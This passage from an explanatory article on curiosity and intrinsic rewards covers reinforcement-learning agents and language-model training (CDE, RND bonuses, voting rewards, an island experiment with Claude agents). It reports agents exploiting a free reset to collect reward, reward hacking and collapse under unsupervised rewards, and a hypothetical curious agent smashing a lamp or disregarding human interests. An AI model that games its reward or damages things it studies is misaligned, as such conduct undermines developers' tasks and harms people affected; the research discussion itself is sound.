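- Metoyer expected a price of 0.1 to be too low and predicted that 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. All 20 did.
- Metoyer also expected farming in KeyCorridor, but almost every agent there gave it up during training.

The experiments used one learning algorithm, PPO, in two small puzzles. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, which could matter a great deal because the failed policies are nearly random. The tests also did not include a novelty reward with a memory that the agent can erase. An agent that can erase this memory might earn the same reward repeatedly by rediscovering the same things. The argument about the delusion box doesn't rule this out, because the box changes only what the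 agent observes.

### Searching for a better reward

Would a reward chosen by trial and error, as in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, be harder to exploit? In a second paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), an automatic search chose the needs. The search covered four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. For each event, it set how important the need was, how much the event relieved it and how fast it grew back, for a total of twelve numbers.

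One search drew 120 candidates at random. Another, CMA-ES, tried the same number but drew later candidates closer to those that had done well. Both scored the candidates on DoorKey and UnlockPickup, which also requires a key and a door. Metoyer then tested the winners on a harder version of KeyCorridor that neither search had used. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, for 20 runs each.

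| Reward added to the task reward | KeyCorridor (new) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs found by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Needs found by random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |

The needs found by search transferred to the new task, KeyCorridor, but only 4 of the 20 CMA-ES runs had mastered it by the end, compared with all 20 for the hand-designed needs. The hand-designed needs had an advantage there because they rewarded only picking up a key and opening the locked door. In UnlockPickup, where they had to use general events, they did much worse than the searched needs. The CMA-ES reward is given only for the first door an agent opens in each episode. KeyCorridor has several doors, and Metoyer suspects that the agent often collects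 this reward before it reaches the locked one.

The search did not protect against tampering. Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and a free reset. Their average success rate was 0.136, compared with 0.829 without the reset and 0.286 for agents with no added reward. No environment in the search had contained a reset, so the search could not select for rewards that withstand one. Metoyer recommends including likely exploits in the search, but this would help only with exploits that someone has thought of.

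### Curiosity as a safety problem

An agent that pursues intrinsic reward at the expense of its task will only fail the task if it is solving a small puzzle, but the same conflict in a much more capable system could harm people. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of a series on AI that learns somewhat as brains do, lists an innate drive for curiosity among the things plausibly essential for general intelligence. If that is right, developers will build in this drive because their systems learn badly without it. The system would then value finding things out for its own sake, and would sometimes have to choose between that and what people want.

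Suppose that smashing the lamp in our room carries a penalty of 0.5, and that the agent's world model considers sixteen outcomes equally likely. The surprise is 4 bits, which gives a reward of 0.8 if β is 0.2. This exceeds the penalty, so the agent smashes the lamp. It then loses its curiosity about smashed lamps, but the lamp stays broken. Rewarding information gain instead would not remove this conflict, because the agent may well learn something from the pieces. A knowledge-seeking agent is hard to delude, but its utility function does not stop it from damaging the things it studies.

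*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues against some people's hope that a curious AI would look after humanity because people are interesting. It says that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Experiments with game-playing agents can't settle this, because the claim is about what a very powerful system would do. But the argument is consistent with how prediction-error rewards work, since an agent gets less and less reward from observing something as it learns to predict it.

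One reply is to bound the reward. According to Metoyer, supporters argue that this reduces the incentive for extreme actions. The DoorKey results are compatible with this argument, because the best policy still solved the task. But they also show that removing the incentive is not enough if training never finds the best policy. Policy invariance has the same limitation, because it also concerns only the best policy.

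Another reply is that a capable system does not need curiosity as a goal. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, accepts that investigating new things is essential but doubts that an AI would do it out of anything like human curiosity. An agent that cares only about opening the box has a reason to try an unfamiliar lever, which might be part of the mechanism, but not to keep watching random pictures that can't affect the box. Some researchers in deep reinforcement learning expect such curiosity to emerge from training on other rewards.

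This requires an agent that can work out which information would be useful. An untrained agent facing a long task with one reward at the end can't do that, which is why designers added a curiosity bonus. A compromise is to give the bonus early in training and withdraw it once the agent can plan its own investigations. Chen and colleagues' Atari results give some support to fading the bonus, at least for task scores. But Barto and Şimşek's playroom agent kept valuing certain actions long after the reward for them had gone, so removing the bonus by setting β to zero may not remove a preference the agent has already learned.

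## How are these rewards used in language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason, the model writes a solution to a problem and a program compares its final answer with a reference answer. The reward comes only at the end of the response and is typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

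### How training narrows the search

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same problem and scores each against the others:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage A and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is sparse reward again, and it is worst on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

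Training can also make the problem worse. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever has worked, so its responses grow more alike, which researchers call entropy collapse. Near-identical responses tend to be all correct or all wrong, in which case the model learns nothing from them. In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) add that two responses with the same outcome get the same advantage even if their reasoning is very different, so nothing encourages a new approach.

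### Bonuses for surprise and novelty

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, first tried to count how often the model had produced similar responses. The numerical summaries they used put most responses into the same few groups, so the counts were of little use. They turned instead to the average surprise per token:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(o_t | q, earlier tokens)

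Here q is the problem, o_t is the token at position t and T is the length of the response. The exponential of B is the response's perplexity, which gives the bonus its name. The bonus cannot exceed a fixed fraction of the task reward:

r = r_ext + ω · min(|r_ext|/κ, αB)

The settings α and κ scale and cap the bonus, and ω is its weight. Suppose ω = α = 1 and κ = 3, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The rewards are then as follows:

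| | Confident response (B = 0.1) | Hesitant response (B = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.67 |

An unlikely but correct response gets the highest reward, and a confident mistake gets the lowest. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, the cap on their bonus would be zero, so the bonus could no longer distinguish confident mistakes from hesitant ones.

Gao and colleagues instead adapted Random Network Distillation (RND), in a method they first named i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE. Here the predictor and target networks both receive a whole problem and response:

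R = ‖f̂(q, o) − f(q, o)‖² / (running standard deviation of this error)

Scoring every token would bias the predictor towards the openings of responses, because few responses are long enough to have a seven-hundredth token. Gao and colleagues pay the bonus only for wrong responses, and they add it after calculating the advantages so that it can't turn a correct response's advantage negative. When all eight responses are wrong, the model now gets a signal that favours the most unusual one. However, when one of the eight responses is correct, a bonus above 0.38 gives a wrong response a positive advantage, so training makes that mistake more likely until it stops being novel.

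The table gives accuracy in percent with GRPO alone and with each bonus.

| Bonus | Benchmark | GRPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Average of four mathematics benchmarks | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| Perplexity | AIME 2024 | 20.8 | 23.3 |
| Perplexity | AIME 2025 | 21.0 | 23.5 |
| Novelty | GSM8K (school word problems) | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Novelty | Countdown-4 (reach a target with four numbers) | 38.7 | 47.4 |
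| Novelty | AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 36.7 |

Both teams used small models, with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Their training setups differed, so the two AIME 2024 rows are not comparable. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Gao and colleagues report a relative gain of 22% on AIME 2024, which amounts to two more problems solved. Their Countdown-4 gain is larger, though accuracy varied between runs, with standard deviations of 4.5 and 5.7 points.

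The perplexity bonus helped only if its weight fell during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2. A linear decay raised it to 48.7, and keeping the weight high and then cutting it abruptly gave the 50.6 in the table. Dai and colleagues also found that ordinary training gradually made the model as confident in its wrong responses as in its correct ones, and that the bonus preserved the difference in confidence.

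A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), warns that easily computed token-level bonuses do not distinguish unusual wording from useful exploration, so a model can raise its score by writing incoherent text. This is a version of the noisy-television problem in which the model produces the noise itself. The cap in CDE offers some protection because, with a suitable weight, a wrong answer cannot earn a higher reward than a correct one, however strange its wording.

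### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Other methods drop the reference answer altogether and reward the model for confident or consistent output. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare many of them. Intuitor, from 2025, rewards self-certainty:

r = average over the response's tokens of D(U ‖ π)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and U gives every token the same probability. With four possible tokens, the reward is 0 bits if the model assigns them equal probabilities, 0.62 bits if it assigns 0.7 to one and 0.1 to each of the others, and 2.99 bits if it assigns 0.97 to one and 0.01 to each of the others.

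TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), also from 2025, samples several responses to each problem. A response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. Computing this reward doesn't require the correct answer, so the model can train on the same problems it has to solve.

CoVo combines consistency with a curiosity bonus:

r = (1/G) ‖Σ Con(y_i) · [cos Vol(y_i), sin Vol(y_i)]‖ + r_cur

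The sum covers the G responses that reach the same answer. Con measures how consistently a response's intermediate steps point to its final answer, and Vol measures how much they stray towards other answers. Each response becomes an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. Two responses with a consistency of 0.8 receive 0.8 if their arrows point the same way, but 0.57 if the arrows are at right angles. The last term, r_cur, is a bonus based on perplexity.

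Rewarding a language model when its answers agree creates another form of the dark room problem, because the answers agree perfectly if the model gives the same one to every problem.

### Five wrong answers out of eight

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. The model samples eight responses, of which five say 15, two say 12 and one says 10. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Answer | Responses | Advantage with the reference answer | Advantage with the vote |
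|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 12 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The vote makes the popular mistake more likely and treats the correct answer just like the other mistake. He et al. calculate how large this effect can become when training also penalises departures from the previous policy with weight β. If the model fully optimises the voted reward, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and starting odds of 5 to 3, the share of responses that say 15 rises from 62.5% to 82%, 92% and then 97% over three rounds, while the share that say 12 falls from 25% to 2%. Real updates are smaller, but He et al. prove that the model still converges on the initial majority answer if the majority does not change and each update makes that answer more likely.

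If 15 had been correct, accuracy would have risen to 97% by the same arithmetic. The method thus depends on the model's most frequent answers usually being right. A curiosity bonus like CoVo's may make the responses more varied, but it doesn't indicate which answer is correct.

The penalty for disagreeing also grows with the size of the majority. When seven of eight responses agree, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this penalty grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity, which suppresses exploration. To address this, it uses the vote to propose an answer and a formal proof to determine whether to accept it.

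### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on the correct answers in three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the voted reward kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five reward methods, and performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

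Of these methods, self-certainty and voting degraded most slowly. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. Yet training on six problems where the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems. Strengthening the model's existing preferences can therefore help on one problem while reinforcing a mistake on another.

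The number of training problems matters too. He and colleagues found training stable with 128 problems or fewer, whereas sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which N problems, each with two possible answers, share a parameter that pushes all the answers the same way. With three votes per problem, the preference for an answer with probability p strengthens at a rate proportional to

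F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Each problem gets only 1/N of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to settle on its own answer. The shared parameter collects a signal from all of them and does not slow down. While p is between 0.21 and 0.79, a small push towards one answer grows, and the model ends up giving that answer to every problem if N exceeds about

N_c = ln(1/δ) / [λ² ln(F*/F)]

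Here δ is the size of the initial push, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F* = 0.096 is the largest value of F, and F is its value at the start. If δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 660 problems when the favourite answers start with a probability of 0.6, and about 3,400 when they start at 0.7. A more confident model can therefore train on more problems before it collapses.

Ding confirmed the formula in simulations. In a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, partly because the connections between problems changed as the network learned.

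*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more favourable to voting. It examines whether the errors in the voted rewards share a component across a batch of problems. If they don't, wrong votes may pull the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so training resembles training on correct answers. Ding's shared parameter represents the opposite case, in which the errors add up.

### Are these rewards curiosity?

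Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that these rewards are not forms of curiosity. Schmidhuber is one of the authors, and in his tradition a curious agent acts to improve its predictions of how the world will respond. CDE's perplexity and both parts of CoVo's reward depend only on the model's own text, so they can show that its output has become more varied, but not that it has learned anything about the world. By the same reasoning, neither Intuitor nor TTRL is a form of curiosity.

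Amayuelas and colleagues propose five conditions for a curious agent, with a behavioural test for each of the first four.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how the environment responds to its actions | It states a prediction before acting, and the tester scores it against the result |
| Its predictions improve through the present interaction | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that did not see the same observations |
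| It chooses actions in order to learn | Of two equally useful actions it prefers the more informative, and loses this preference without the intrinsic reward |
| It keeps what it has learned | Its accuracy survives the loss of its context, but not the loss of its stored memory as well |
| It chooses what to investigate | None given |

A system meets the last condition only if nobody has given it a question. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, fail it because people define the problem. WorldLLM comes closer to the ideal and meets the other four conditions. It keeps hypotheses about its environment in plain language, revises them after each round of observations, and seeks out results that its hypotheses predict badly.

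The conditions exclude RND as well as language-model bonuses, because RND doesn't predict the results of actions. But RND was a breakthrough in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a bonus can help without meeting the conditions, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that varied output is useful. Their verdict on CDE also doesn't clearly apply to another of its bonuses, which rewards disagreement among several predictions of whether a response will succeed. A program outside the model checks the answer, so these predictions do concern feedback from the world, though that feedback is very limited.

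Amayuelas and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that a language model already improves its predictions as observations accumulate in its context, without changing its weights. They agree that this can meet the first two conditions, but reply that the model does not choose actions in order to learn from them, and that it loses the improvement when the context runs out. The second is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that an agent can run a command and read the output without getting better at predicting what the next command will do. The third is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. They reply that it usually does so between episodes, which is too late to guide the agent's next action.

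### Using the context as a world model

The objection about context raises a practical possibility. Rewards for learning progress are expensive because the world model has to retrain after each observation, whereas a model that learns from its context only has to read the observation. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether such a model could supply the reward for a separate policy. Their reward for an observation s_t is

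r_t = Σ over later steps k of [log ρ(s_k | history) − log ρ(s_k | history without s_t)]

The predictor, ρ, has fixed weights. The formula measures how much worse its later predictions become when one observation is hidden from it. A burst of noise doesn't help with later predictions, but an observation that teaches the agent a general rule improves many of them.

In the room with the lamp and the screen, this works if the agent presses the screen button at every step, because one random picture doesn't help predict the next. But if the agent presses the button and then waits, the picture stays on the screen. Seeing it makes the next observation certain instead of a one-in-four guess, so the agent gets a reward of 2 bits without having learned anything about how the room works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals the expected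 information gain in every environment where one state influences the next.

The problem disappears when the result of each action does not depend on the current state, as in separate experiments. The reward then approaches the information gain as the number of experiments grows. Researchers tested the reward by training policies to map an unknown function, play the code-breaking game Mastermind and discover the rules of a potion-mixing game. Rewarding surprise worked well in the two games when they had no randomness. With noise, it did worse than random choices in all three tasks, while the new reward and a version of learning progress remained effective.

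This partly answers Amayuelas and colleagues, since the policy chose its actions to learn. But nothing learned in the context persisted after it ended, and each predictor was a network trained for a specific task. Elmoznino and colleagues caution that large general-purpose models often give poorly calibrated probabilities, which would distort the reward.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The methods described so far all compute a reward, but *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) uses none. The researchers put 13 agents, each running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. A program told them to begin and, whenever they stopped, to continue. Every hour the island and the model's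 context were reset, but each agent kept its notes.

Over 30 hours, the agents climbed hills, built towers, drew pictures with cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Some ran experiments. One agent noticed that a block went unusually high when thrown during a jump, guessed that the block inherited the agent's speed, and correctly predicted that a block thrown while falling wouldn't go as far. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this.

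Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents whose notes were blank.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
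| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the notes. The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores did not change. Another agent had wrongly noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

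The experiment shows that a capable model can gather useful knowledge without a computed reward while it explores. But the agents' instructions and training could have motivated them to explore. Each agent in the task comparison had a file that described it as "naturally curious", easily bored and very fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file and with a shorter prompt, but didn't include them in that comparison. The model had also learned from a vast amount of human writing before the experiment. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), an earlier study of agents without tasks, attributes their habits largely to training data and model design. An untrained agent has no such habits, so there is still reason to give it an exploration bonus.

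The comparison also doesn't show whether a computed reward would have worked better, because the other agents had no experience at all. Such a reward might have helped one of the 13 explorers, which drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never discovered how to jump onto a platform. A reward for learning progress would probably have shrunk as the drawings became routine, giving the agent a reason to try something else.
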